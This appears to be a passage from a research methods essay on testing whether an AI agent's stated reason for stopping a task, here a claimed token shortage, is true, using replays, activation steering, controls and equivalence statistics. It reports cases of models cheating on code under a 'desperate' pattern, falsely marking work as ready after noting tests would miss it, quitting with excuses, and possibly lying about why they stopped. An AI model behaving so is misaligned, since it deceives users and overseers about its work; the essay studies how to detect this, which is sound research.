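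Experimenters can reduce suspicion with believable details. A counter that suddenly gains 800,000 tokens looks staged, and so does a patient called Test Patient. They can also search the reasoning traces for mentions of a test, though a model may recognise one without writing so. More directly, they can add peralice's line to half of the replays at each budget, which gives all the agents in that half the same reason to expect a test. If the larger budget reduces stopping by 20 points without the line and 19 points with it, a difference in suspicion probably didn't cause the reduction. If the effect disappears with the line, suspicion could have caused the original effect, or agents that know about the benchmark might finish the job whatever their budget.

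### Changing the model from the inside

Researchers can change the model's internal activity instead of the prompt's wording. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to recognisable things like a topic or a mood. In a method called steering, researchers represent such a pattern as a direction and add more or less of it while the model is working. This requires no sentence that the model could interpret as permission, an instruction or a clue that it is in a test.

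In April 2026, Anthropic published work on patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that function somewhat like emotions. According to *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, a pattern Anthropic calls the "desperate" vector became active when the model recognised it was using up its token budget. When the researchers amplified this vector, the model wrote broken code, took poor shortcuts and tried to cheat on programming tasks. It could do this without any sign of desperation in its writing.

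This is a plausible link between a believed shortage and bad work, but the reported effects concern how the model works, not whether it stops. The pattern also isn't specific to tokens, since in Anthropic's experiments it grew stronger as the model repeatedly failed at a task it couldn't complete. If an experimenter weakened the pattern and the walker agent then placed the order, something like desperation had contributed to the stop. That desperation could have come from a shortage of tokens or from the supplier's impossible paperwork, so the agent's stated reason would remain untested.

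In the 250-call experiment from the same article, the model failed "silently", with no apologetic or hurried language, in 20% to 44% of runs under pressure. The 44% came from runs with the hidden cap of 250 tokens, so those failures aren't evidence that a sense of shortage was involved. The experimenter also had no access to the model's activations, so they couldn't check whether the pattern was active in any run.

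### The halt vector

Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, steered the decision to stop thinking. They worked with a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, that tends to keep reasoning long after it has settled on an answer to a mathematics problem. To find their direction, they took problems the model solved correctly and located the point where it became confident of the right answer and stayed confident. Then they subtracted the average activation before that point from the average after it:

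direction = average activation after − average activation before

During generation, they added this direction, scaled to length 1, to the activation at one layer:

new activation = old activation + (α/100) × N × direction

N is the typical size of an activation, and α is the steering strength as a percentage of N. At layer 18 of 28, the correlation between steering strength and reasoning length was −0.82, so stronger steering made the model finish sooner. Equally strong steering along a different direction, which another team had linked to confidence in a different model, barely changed the length.

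Steering also made the model less accurate. At a strength of 10%, the reasoning became 31% shorter, but accuracy fell from 72% to about 56%. At layer 6, the same strength reduced accuracy to 14%, and steering in the opposite direction kept the model from finishing. Jayabahu and Adeleke then tried to train the behaviour into the model permanently. When they rewarded it only for moving far along the direction, its other internal activity changed too, and in the worst case it wrote 43% more and got only 57% of answers right. They had more success training it to reproduce the whole steered activation, with everything outside the direction held at its normal value. On unseen problems, that version's reasoning was about 24% shorter, with little change in accuracy.

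A model that ends its chain of thought after finding the answer has no required work left, so it hasn't stopped early. The result is still relevant because it shows that an experimenter can make a model stop or continue without changing anything it might give as a reason. Jayabahu and Adeleke note that the direction separates late reasoning from early reasoning, so adding it pushes the model towards what it usually does at the end. An experimenter could probably keep the walker agent working by subtracting the direction, but that wouldn't show whether tokens were the reason it had stopped.

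### Whether the effect depends on the right variable

A more relevant experiment would steer the model along a direction for the displayed budget. The experimenter could record activations in runs that show 5,000 tokens and in runs that show 140,000, subtract the first average from the second, and add the difference to the model's activations in runs where the agent stopped. If the agent then continued, that alone wouldn't show that its belief about the budget had caused the stop, because almost any change of that size might disturb the model enough to alter its behavior.

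*What Would Falsify It?* proposes a standard for such claims. Every intervention needs a control that matches it as closely as possible but carries no information about the variable in question, and only the excess counts as evidence:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the matched control

The paper's strongest example, from the multiple-choice questions in which an outside judge endorses a wrong answer, shows why the choice of control matters. In one model, the experimenter found a direction that predicted almost perfectly which answer the judge had endorsed (R² = 0.95). Editing the model's activity along this direction changed its explanation more than editing it along a random direction of similar shape, which would usually be accepted as good evidence. The experimenter then repeated the whole procedure with the labels scrambled, so that the new direction no longer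 tracked the judge's answer. Editing along this new direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

For the walker agent, the equivalent control is to shuffle the labels "5,000" and "140,000" among the recorded runs, compute a new direction from the shuffled labels and steer with it. If the real direction reduces stopping by 30 points and the shuffled one reduces it by 20, only 10 points depend on the budget. The same subtraction applies to the prompt experiment, where the budget line changes stopping by 20 points and the encouragement changes it by 18, so only 2 points depend on the budget.

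Under the standard, the experimenter should also measure the size of each edit, because two directions of the same nominal length can change the activations by different amounts. One of the four models in the paper passed the test on one measure, but the edits were unequal in size, which weakens the result. The experimenter should also choose the layer before seeing how steering there affects the outcome. Jayabahu and Adeleke chose layer 18 partly because steering worked best there, which is sensible for building a tool but tends to inflate an estimate of the effect. In their later tests on unseen problems, neither a random direction nor the confidence direction shortened the reasoning much, which partly offsets this problem.

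Finding the budget in a model's activations also doesn't show that it affects the decision to stop. If the prompt contains a counter, some layer will almost certainly represent the number, just as it represents the patient's name. When an intervention does no better than its control, the paper concludes only that the causal claim is "not established", because the model could use the information in another layer or in a form the direction doesn't capture.

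## What it shows when the model stops anyway

Suppose the agent in the walker case stops and cites a shortage of tokens. An experimenter then replays the case 80 times, with the counter showing 5,000 tokens in 40 replays and 140,000 in the other 40. The agent stops early in 24 replays at the low figure and 22 at the high one. It could have produced these invented results even if its stated reason was true, though stopping so often with plenty of tokens displayed seems to count against that reason. The experimenter has to rule out several ways a true reason could be compatible with these results before drawing the conclusion of the numbered argument about unchanged stops.

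### Too few runs

The stopping rates are 60% and 55%, so the larger budget reduced stopping by 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is:

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/40 + 0.55 × 0.45/40) = 0.05 ± 0.22

The range is about −17 to +27 points, so the larger budget may have prevented almost half of the stops or caused additional ones.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using formulas like this one for samples smaller than a few hundred, because they assume many independent results. Newcombe's method, which works better for small samples, gives −16 to +25 points here, so the choice of formula matters little. Whether the replays are independent could matter more, because if the 40 at each figure come from only four or five original runs, the true uncertainty is probably larger than either interval shows.

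The two rates would not differ significantly. Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often wrongly conclude from such a result that there is no effect. With 40 replays per condition, an experimenter would miss a real drop in the stopping rate from 60% to 40% about 55% of the time, even though the larger budget would have prevented a third of the stops.

### Testing for the absence of an effect

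*Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) explains that no statistical test can confirm that an effect is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. Before collecting data, the experimenter chooses a margin, such as 10 points. One test then checks whether the data rule out a drop in stopping of 10 points or more, and another checks whether they rule out a rise of that size. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the experimenter can treat the two budgets as equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −10 and +10.

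The 90% interval for the walker replays runs from −13 to +23, so they fail the test. They could hardly have passed it, because the interval would have run from −18 to +18 even if the agent had stopped in 24 replays at each figure.

Knopov and Shvai (2026) describe a real case of this in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. An earlier study ran two training methods twice each, and their scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study could not establish that the methods were equivalent within 0.01. Knopov and Shvai calculate that it had only about a 3% chance of doing so, and that it would have needed 12 runs per method even if the methods were identical.

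For two stopping rates, Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* give a formula for the number of runs in each condition:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × π × (1 − π) / d²

Here π is the stopping rate in both conditions and d is the margin. For tests at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.645. For 80% power, z₂ is 1.282, which corresponds to a 10% chance of failure, because the formula splits the allowed 20% equally between the two tests. With a stopping rate of 60% and a margin of 10 points:

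n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.10² ≈ 411

The experimenter therefore needs about 410 replays per condition, roughly ten times as many as in the example. Halving the margin to 5 points would quadruple the number to about 1,640. The formula also assumes that the budget has no effect. If the budget reduces stopping by 3 points, the experimenter needs about 610 replays per condition to show that the effect is below 10 points.

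If an agent says it stopped for lack of tokens, its explanation implies that it would stop less often with more tokens. The experimenter may therefore be able to run a smaller experiment that only rules out a drop in the stopping rate. This takes one test and about 300 replays per condition.

The margin should be smaller than any effect that would support the stated reason. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that changing a preference made no significant difference to its models' results, and that the conditions were equivalent within 5 points. But, as the paper acknowledges, 5 points was also the smallest change it counted as a preference effect, so the result did not rule out an effect of that size. The paper also kept the outcomes for each condition without linking them across conditions, which prevented a more sensitive paired test. An experimenter who replays stopped runs should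 record which original run each replay came from.

Some researchers calculate the margin from the data afterwards. For the 80 walker replays, the smallest margin that would pass is about 23 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" because they show which effects the data rule out, but not that the remaining ones are negligible. The paper treats a result as inconclusive when its bound is larger than the smallest effect anyone would care about, and the walker result is inconclusive by that standard.

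*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a benchmark for sycophancy (models' tendency to agree with users), draws the same distinction. For one small model, Qwen3-4B, it confirmed that any effect of position on free-form answers was smaller than 4.5 points, a margin set in advance. For multiple-choice questions, the bound on this effect was 15.2 points, and the paper lists the result as "unresolved".

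An experimenter can also compare how well the data fit specific hypotheses. The 5-point difference in the walker case is about 2.3 times as likely if the budget has no effect as if the budget reduces stopping by 20 points. This evidence is too weak to justify rejecting the agent's stated reason.

Very large samples have the opposite problem, because even a negligible effect can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what models can report about their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials, so it reports how tightly the data bound the size of the effect. A study of stopping with thousands of replays might find a statistically significant drop of 1 point, which would hardly support the agent's claim that it stopped for lack of tokens.

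### When nearly every run stops

The same influence can look negligible or large depending on how likely the agent was to stop in the first place. Suppose the agent stops in 99% of replays with the smaller budget, which is odds of 99 to 1. If the larger budget halves those odds, the agent still stops in 98% of replays, a drop of 1 point. If the agent had started at 60%, halving the odds would have reduced stopping to 43%, a drop of 17 points.

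An equivalence test doesn't protect against this. At a stopping rate of 99%, the formula above requires only 17 replays per condition for a 10-point margin, so the budgets would easily pass as equivalent. The simple formula for a confidence interval also fails. If all 40 replays in each condition stop, it gives an interval of zero width, as though the experimenter had measured the effect perfectly, whereas Newcombe's method gives −9 to +9 points.

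*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) contains an extreme example. The experimenters asked GPT-3.5, an early chat model, to choose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite movie star. In 520 runs both prizes were certain, and in another 520 each had a 1% probability. The model chose the kiss all 1,040 times. Its preference may have been weaker in one condition, but the choices couldn't show this, and more runs of the same question probably wouldn't have helped.

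The unchanged replays reveal this problem because they show how often the agent stops without any intervention. If the rate is near 100%, the experimenter can restart from an earlier point or use transcripts in which the agent stops about half the time. Counting the steps before each stop may also reveal an effel that doesn't appear in the stopping rate. Keeping only the runs that stop most reliably makes the problem worse. The rate can also be too low. If the original stop was a rare accident and only 2% of unchanged replays stop, there are almost no stops for a larger budget to prevent.

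### When the change doesn't reach the agent's decision

An agent may overlook the new counter or distrust it. The usual check is to ask copies of the agent how many tokens remain, but a correct answer from a copy doesn't guarantee that the original agent used the figure when it decided to stop.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found this kind of mismatch in a simple game. The small model gpt-oss-20b had to cross a grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The experimenters examined three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. When they asked the model separately about the same position, it correctly reported every time that the way was blocked. These three cases were chosen because they were failures, so they can't show how common the mismatch is. But Okcu and colleagues also looked at 682 points where the model's preferred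 move changed during its reasoning. At least one of its six reports about its position changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, at only 14 of those points.

They warn that a separate question can draw out information that the model did not use in the original decision. The walker agent might likewise read the counter only because someone asked about it, and otherwise keep acting on an earlier estimate of 5,000 tokens. Its stated reason would then be correct, and the experiment would have failed to change its belief. The experimenter should therefore also check whether the agent plans more work when the counter shows the larger budget.

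An agent may also believe the new figure and find that it makes no difference. This happens if both budgets fall short of the roughly 30,000 tokens the order takes, or if both are more than enough. Even 40,000 may be too small if the agent wants to keep 20,000 in reserve for problems with the supplier. Before choosing the budgets, the experimenter should therefore ask copies of the agent how many tokens they would need to finish the job safely.

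### Effects that cancel out

A larger budget could keep the agent working in some cases and lead it to quit in others, for example by encouraging an ambitious plan that it later abandons. If the larger budget reduces stopping by 20 percentage points in half of the cases and raises it by 20 in the rest, the average effect is zero. More replays would only make the estimate of that average more precise, and an equivalence test would pass.

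In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 difficult science questions, each 100 times with a prompt beginning "Please" and 100 times with one beginning "I order you". Overall, the two wordings produced no significant difference in performance, but on individual questions the share of correct answers differed by as much as 61 percentage points in favour of one wording and 63 in favour of the other. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of much more than 20 points on any of 198 questions, so the largest differences were almost certainly real. The study measured correct answers rather than stopping, but one line in a prompt could plausibly affect stopping just as unevenly.

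To detect this, the experimenter has to replay each original run many times at both budgets and see how much the effect varies. Suppose there are 20 replays of each run at each budget. With a stopping rate of 60%, chance alone would make the measured effects vary between runs with a standard deviation of:

√(2 × 0.60 × 0.40 / 20) = 0.155, or 15.5 points

If the measured effects have a standard deviation of 25 points, the real effects have a standard deviation of about √(25² − 15.5²) = 20 points. The average effect could still be zero, but the budget clearly matters in many of the runs. The experimenter could then look for what the affected runs have in common, and should confirm any pattern with new replays, since some pattern will usually appear by chance.

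### When the agent has already settled on stopping

A replay may start after the agent has, in effect, already decided. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where reasoning models settle on an answer to a mathematics, science or logic problem. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, often well before the reasoning ended. gemma-4-26B-A4B-it reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43% to 68%.

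When Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning before this point, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven because, for the early changes, they also removed all the later reasoning, where the model could have corrected the errors. They didn't test agents that use tools, and they caution that such agents may not have a single point of commitment.

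Okcu and colleagues tested commitment in an agent, again in the grid game. They took 240 partial reasoning traces, added a sentence to each asserting that the model's second choice was the correct move, and made the model choose immediately. The table covers the 201 cases in which the suggested move differed from the one the model eventually made in the original run.

| Probability of the model's eventual move before the insertion | Cases in which the model switched to the suggested move |
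|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the suggestion's effect came mostly from its content. The suggestion also had less effect later in the reasoning. Confidence tends to rise as the reasoning progresses, so the influences of confidence and progress are hard to separate. The correlation between confidence and switching was −0.42, but it shrank to −0.18 once Okcu and colleagues controlled for progress.

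Even at the highest confidence, most choices could still change. However, the inserted sentence told the model which move was correct, while a token counter only supplies a fact that the agent has to apply. Another experiment is closer to a replay with a new counter. It combined the grid from one decision with reasoning the model had written about a different decision. On average, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move the old reasoning had led to, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made on the grid it was being shown. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the move in 5.8% of cases.

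The walker agent could similarly keep following its earlier remarks about a shortage, and telling it to ignore them might not help much. If the larger budget reduces stopping in replays that begin before those remarks but not in replays that begin after them, the null result in the later-starting replays only means that the change came too late.

### When another cause is enough

The agent may have had two reasons to stop, each sufficient on its own. In this invented example, the experimenter changes both the displayed budget and the supplier's paperwork, and runs 100 replays of each of the four combinations. The figures are stopping rates.

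| | Difficult paperwork | Simple paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens shown | 94% | 90% |
| 140,000 tokens shown | 91% | 22% |

In the original situation, with few tokens and difficult paperwork, the model stops in 94% of replays. Raising the token budget alone reduces this by 3 points, and simplifying the paperwork alone reduces it by 4. Doing both reduces it by 72 points. An experimenter who changed one factor at a time would probably conclude that neither mattered. If the paperwork were the only cause, simplifying it alone would have prevented most of the stops.

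Philosophers have long discussed this problem, which they call overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains it with David Lewis's 1973 account of causal dependence. An event E depends on C if E would have happened with C and would not have happened without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. By this test the shattering depended on neither rock, yet it would be odd to say that neither broke the bottle.

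Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more permissive definition in which, roughly, a factor can be a cause if changing it would change the outcome under some suitable setting of the other factors. Suzy's rock then counts as a cause, because it would have made the difference if Billy had not thrown. In the walker example, raising the budget makes little difference while the paperwork is difficult, but reduces stopping by 68 points once the paperwork is simple. The budget shortage can therefore count as a cause of the original stop, even though removing it alone had almost no effect.

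This may give the agent's stated reason too much credit. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's rock would have broken it. Philosophers call this preemption, and *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) argues that Halpern and Pearl's theory has trouble distinguishing it from overdetermination, in which both causes take effect. Similarly, the agent could have given up because of the paperwork before the token count had any influence, and the table of stopping rates would look the same. Its claim to have stopped for lack of tokens would then be false, even though the shortage would have stopped it a little later.

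The experimenter can test this by restarting the run before the agent sees the paperwork. If the agent already tends to stop at that point when the counter shows 5,000, the shortage influenced it before the paperwork could. If it keeps working until it reads the supplier's forms and then quits at once, the paperwork better explains the stop.

It is unclear how often models stop for two reasons that are each sufficient. Mueller writes about components inside neural networks, where researchers have found preemption, meaning that when they disable one component, another takes over its function. As of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller notes that several causes usually add to one another, so each still has a measurable effect. But stopping is a yes-or-no outcome, and two influences that add up inside the model may each be strong enough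 alone to make it stop.

Mueller recommends changing several factors together and adding a possible cause where it was absent. For the walker agent, that would mean showing it a budget of 5,000 in runs where it normally continues. If it then stops, a shortage can make this agent stop, whatever happened in the original run.

Testing every combination of five possible causes with two settings each would mean 32 combinations and, at 410 replays per combination, more than 13,000 replays. Starting with all five factors favourable takes fewer replays. If the agent then mostly continues, the experimenter can restore the unfavourable settings one at a time to see which make it stop. If it still stops, the main cause is probably something else. Any substitute reason the agent gives after the budget rises is a natural candidate for one of the factors.

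### What a sound null result allows the experimenter to conclude

Suppose the experimenter repeats the test with 410 replays per condition and finds stopping rates of 60% and 59%. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +7 points, well within the 10-point margin. Suppose also that copies of the agent report the new budget correctly and plan more work, the replays begin before the agent first mentioned tokens, the effect doesn't vary much between runs, and simplifying the paperwork doesn't reveal an effect. The experimenter can then conclude that showing this agent 140,000 tokens instead of 5,000 changes its average stopping rate by less than 10 points on these tasks.

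That is enough to reject a shortage of tokens as the main explanation of these stops. If the larger budget never causes a stop, it would have prevented fewer than 10 stops in every 100 replays, or at most about one in six of the stops. The agent's reason could still have been correct in some of those runs.

The conclusion applies only to the change the experimenter made. Okcu and colleagues interpret a null result of their own just as narrowly. They tried to redirect the agent's moves by adding a particular pattern to its internal activity, and succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random pattern of equal size. They conclude only that this kind of edit didn't control the move, and leave open whether the model used the information in some other way.

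A small effect at each step can also add up. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns that its bounds, which come from texts after a fixed number of revisions, don't limit effects that accumulate slowly over repeated rounds. Suppose an agent's chance of stopping at each step is 2% with a small budget and 1% with a large one. That 1-point difference would pass almost any equivalence test of a single step. But after 50 steps, the agent would still be working in 36% of runs with the small budget and 61% with the large one. This is another reason to follow each replay to its end.

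### Mistaken reasons and lies

A null result can show that an agent was wrong about why it stopped, but not that it lied. Lying usually means saying something you believe to be false in order to mislead someone. A person who blames a headache on the weather may be mistaken, and an agent that cites its token count may have produced a common explanation without any information about the real cause.

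To show that the agent lied, an experimenter would first need evidence that it had information about the real cause when it gave its reason. A correct answer to a later question is weak evidence of this because, as Okcu and colleagues note, the question may bring out information that the agent had not used. Finding the paperwork represented in the model's internal activity is also weak evidence, because the agent had read the forms and some trace of them would probably be there anyway. A line in the reasoning trace such as "these forms are too tedious, so I'll say I'm out of tokens" would be much stronger evidence because it includes both the real cause and the plan to hide it, though it could still be misleading.

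The experimenter would also need evidence that the false reason served to mislead. They could look for this by varying whether the user can check it. In half of the replays, the agent is told that the user will see a log of its token use, and in the other half, only its final message. The counter shows the agent 140,000 tokens in both. Suppose the agent stops equally often in both groups but blames a shortage of tokens in 60% of its messages when the user can't check and 5% when the user can. This would suggest that the agent gives the false reason when the user is unlikely to detect it.

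Even then, mentioning a log may have led the agent to look at its counter more carefully and correct an honest mistake. The experimenter can test this by telling a third group that the harness keeps a log of token use that nobody will read. If the false reason is as rare in that group as in the group told that the user can read the log, the mention of the log probably made the agent more accurate. If the false reason is rare only when the user can read the log, deception becomes much more plausible.

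## What it shows when stopping changes partly or fully

Suppose the walker agent stops early in 60% of replays when the counter shows 5,000 tokens and in 40% when it shows 140,000. Suppose also that there are enough replays to rule out chance, and that the controls for wording suggest the number caused the difference. Then the agent's belief that it was short of tokens had some effect on stopping. But we can't tell from these rates whether that belief caused the stop in a few runs and had no effect in the others, made stopping somewhat more likely in every run, or only made the agent stop sooner in runs where it would have stopped anyway.

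### What a drop from 60% to 40% can mean

Replaying each run many times can reveal effects that cancel out, and it can also show whether the shortage decided the outcome of some runs or influenced all of them. With 20 replays of each run at each figure, if the shortage influenced every run equally, the measured stopping rates would drop by about 20 percentage points, varying only by chance with a standard deviation of about 15 points. The overall rates would be the same if a fifth of the runs went from always stopping to never stopping while the rest stayed at 50%, but the measured drops would then have a standard deviation of about 42 points, with one cluster near 100 and another near zero.

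*Why do models task game* describes a case in which one change had a full effect on one run and none on another. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to make a dashboard load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked, and to mark the work as ready only if it succeeded. In one run it met the time limit by spoiling the display, noted in its reasoning that the automatic tests wouldn't catch this, and marked the work as ready. The experimenters restarted the run just before that decision and added a message saying that the missing test was active again. The behaviour disappeared, while a placebo message saying that the test was still off had at most a small effect.

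In the other run, where the model's timing tool had been giving erratic results, the model marked the work as ready in 73 of 96 replays without the message and 55 of 57 with it. Pooling the two runs would have produced a partial effect that described neither. The behaviour was a false claim of success, not an admitted early stop, but the first run comes close to a complete test of a reason stated in a model's reasoning.

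An experimenter with access to a model's token probabilities can also test within a single run whether the stated cause made stopping more likely. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, hold a response fixed, change the prompt, and measure how the probability of each next token shifts. For the walker agent, the experimenter would keep the transcript, change the counter and measure the probability that the next call is "finish". A fall from 90% to 70% would show that the shortage made stopping more likely, even though the agent would usually stop either way. This method may underestimate the effect, because any earlier remarks about running low stay in the transcript.

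Raising the budget in several steps gives further evidence. If the shortage is the deciding factor in only some runs, each of those runs should switch from stopping to continuing near the budget the agent thinks it needs, and the others should hardly change. If the shortage makes stopping somewhat more likely in every run, the stopping rate should fall gradually in all of them. A gradual fall is weaker evidence, because it can also happen when the agent is unsure how much budget it needs.

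An effect can show up in when a model stops even if it barely shows up in how often it stops. In *Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming*, a small open model, Qwen-3-Coder-30B, had to add an automatic check for type errors (a kind of programming mistake) to a software package and then commit its work. The prompt also told the model to fix the type errors already in the package, and the check blocked the commit until it had done so. The experimenters varied the number of these errors and ran the task 100 times at each level.

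| Type errors | Runs that quit without committing | Median steps before quitting | Quitting runs with no edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 56 | 2% |
| 51 | 64% | 20 | 78% |
| 258 | 76% | 17 | 93% |

When the number of errors increased from 10 to 258, the quitting rate rose by 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 31. The way the model quit changed much more, since it nearly always tried some repairs first with 10 errors and hardly ever did with 258. The median step counts include only runs that quit, so they don't compare identical groups. The experiment also changed the real amount of work and did not start from a reason the model had given.

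A larger budget could likewise change when the walker agent stops more than whether it stops. Suppose the experimenter saves money by following each replay for only 20 steps. If agents with the small budget have a 4.5% chance of stopping at each step, and those with the large budget have a 2.5% chance, 60% and 40% will have stopped by then. But if ordering the walker takes 100 steps, 99% of agents with the small budget and 92% of those with the large one will stop before they finish. The agent's belief that its budget is short would then affect when it quits but have very little effect on whether the patient gets a walker.

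A partial effect can also mean that the experimenter removed only part of the cause. In the first dashboard run, the experimenters repeatedly resampled the sentence in which the model noted that nothing enforced the check on appearance. False claims of success fell from 53 of 82 replays to 40 of 77, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.105). The experimenters suggest the effect was only partial because several earlier sentences in the transcript made the same point. The message about the restored test contradicted all of those sentences.

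### How many stops depended on the shortage

The experimenter can put limits on the share of stops that depended on the shortage without knowing which of these accounts is right. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity, PN. For a stop that happened when the counter showed 5,000, it is the probability that the stop would not have happened if the counter had shown 140,000. If p₁ is the stopping rate at the low figure and p₀ the rate at the high one, then:

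max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

With stop rates of 60% at the low budget figure and 40% at the high one, PN lies between one third and 1. The bounds follow from 100 hypothetical replays, each with a fixed outcome at each figure, of which 60 stop at the low figure and 40 at the high one. PN is lowest if all 40 are among the 60. The other 20 then stopped only because of the low figure, and 20 is a third of 60. PN is highest if the 40 that stop at the high figure are exactly the 40 that continue at the low one. All 60 stops at the low figure then depended on it, and the high figure caused 40 new ones.

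That extreme is hard to believe, because the larger budget would have to cause a great many stops. If we assume it never causes any, PN is exactly one third. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention", meaning that exposure to a risk never protects anyone. The upper limit can fall below 1 even without this assumption. If stopping dropped from 80% to 60%, only 40 in every 100 replays would continue with the larger budget, so at most 40 of the 80 stops could have depended on the shortage.

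Courts face the same question when they decide whether an exposure caused a particular person's illness. According to Tian and Pearl, they have often required the exposure to more than double the risk, because PN is then above one half. For the walker agent, the equivalent would be a larger budget that cuts stopping by more than half, for example from 60% to 25%. A smaller drop doesn't prove that most stops would have happened anyway, since one third is only the lower limit on PN unless monotonicity holds.

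These limits assume that the choice of budget for each replay doesn't depend on anything that affects stopping. Replaying the same runs at both budgets ensures this. The formula also treats the two rates as exact, but with 100 replays at each budget, the drop could be anywhere from about 6 to 34 points, so one third is a rough estimate.

Monotonicity is harder to check, because the two overall rates can be the same whether the larger budget causes a few stops or none. Pona and colleagues prove that their method's individual predictions average out to the effect across all runs, but many different sets of individual outcomes have the same average. Replaying each run several times can help. Suppose stopping falls from 80% to 20% in half of the runs and rises from 40% to 60% in the other half. The overall rates are still 60% and 40%, but the larger budget causes some stops in the second half.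 In the first half, at least 60 of every 80 stops depended on the shortage. The second half adds 40 stops for every 80 in the first, so at least 60 of every 120 stops overall depended on the shortage, which raises the lower limit from a third to a half.

The definition also assumes that a replay at the other figure would have had one particular outcome. For a language model, this is the outcome when sampling uses the same random numbers. If PN is one third, the shortage may have been decisive in a third of the runs that stopped or, in every run, in a third of the random draws that led to a stop. PN alone therefore can't distinguish between the accounts of a partial effect.

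*Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the limits to ordered outcomes, which is useful if the experimenter cares about how far the agent got. In the walker case, the outcomes might be "no prescription", "prescription but no order" and "walker ordered". The experimenter could then estimate the probability that an agent that stopped without a prescription would have got further with more tokens.

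### What the agent says when it stops again

The agent will stop in some replays even with the larger budget, and the reasons it then gives are also evidence. The table combines what the agent does after the change with what it reports.

| What the agent does | What it reports | What could explain this | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | No reason for stopping | The shortage mattered, the change worked by another route, or the agent would have continued anyway | Unchanged replays and placebo edits |
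| Stops | The old reason, which no longer holds | The agent missed or distrusted the new figure, followed its earlier remarks, or used a stock phrase | What copies believe about the budget, and replays from an earlier point |
| Stops | A substitute reason | There is a real second cause, or the agent is justifying a stop it would have made regardless | Replays that remove the new cause as well |
| Stops | No reason | The cause is unknown, or the agent treats the job as done | Whether it claims completion, and factors it has not mentioned |

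The agent may still say "I am nearly out of tokens" when the counter shows 140,000 left. If the manipulation check shows that copies of the agent know the new figure and plan more work, the sentence is probably a stock phrase or a leftover from earlier in the transcript. If not, the agent may still believe it is nearly out of tokens.

When the agent gives no reason for stopping, it may have changed its view of what the job requires. In one run with 258 type errors, Qwen-3-Coder-30B wrote that the existing errors were "not part of the requirements", although the prompt had told it to fix any that came up. Someone labeling the transcript could record this as a claim of completion or as a reason for leaving the errors alone. The labeling rules should cover such cases before the replays begin.

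A substitute reason may be a rationalisation, but there are other possible explanations. Suppose the agent stops in 40 of 100 replays with the larger budget, and in 30 of those 40 it now cites the supplier's paperwork. It may have been going to stop anyway and picked the next plausible excuse. The paperwork may also have been a real second cause from the start, as in the earlier example of overdetermination. Or the larger budget may have let the agent work long enough to reach the paperwork for the first time. In that case the new reason is no evidence against the old one, because the agent hadn't yet read the forms when it originally stopped.

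To separate these possibilities, the experimenter can keep the larger budget and also simplify the paperwork. If the paperwork was a real cause in all 30 replays, the number of stops should fall from 40 to about 10. If about 40 replays still stop and most now cite the late hour, the agent's reasons seem to come after the decision to stop. The simplified forms should still take about the same number of steps, because removing obstacle after obstacle may make the job so short that any agent would finish it.

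The experimenter can also add an excuse to half of the replays, such as a note that the clinic's website is slow today, even though every page loads normally. If many agents that see the note cite the website but stop no more often than agents that don't see it, they are picking up reasons that don't affect the decision. *Why do models task game* reports a similar case in its dashboard task, where the experimenters deliberately made the timing tool unreliable. DeepSeek V4 Pro regularly cited the unreliable timings when it marked its work as ready without confirming that it met the limit. The post calls this an excuse, but the bad timings may also have made the model more willing to skip the check. Comparing how often it skipped the check with reliable and unreliable timings would show whether they did.

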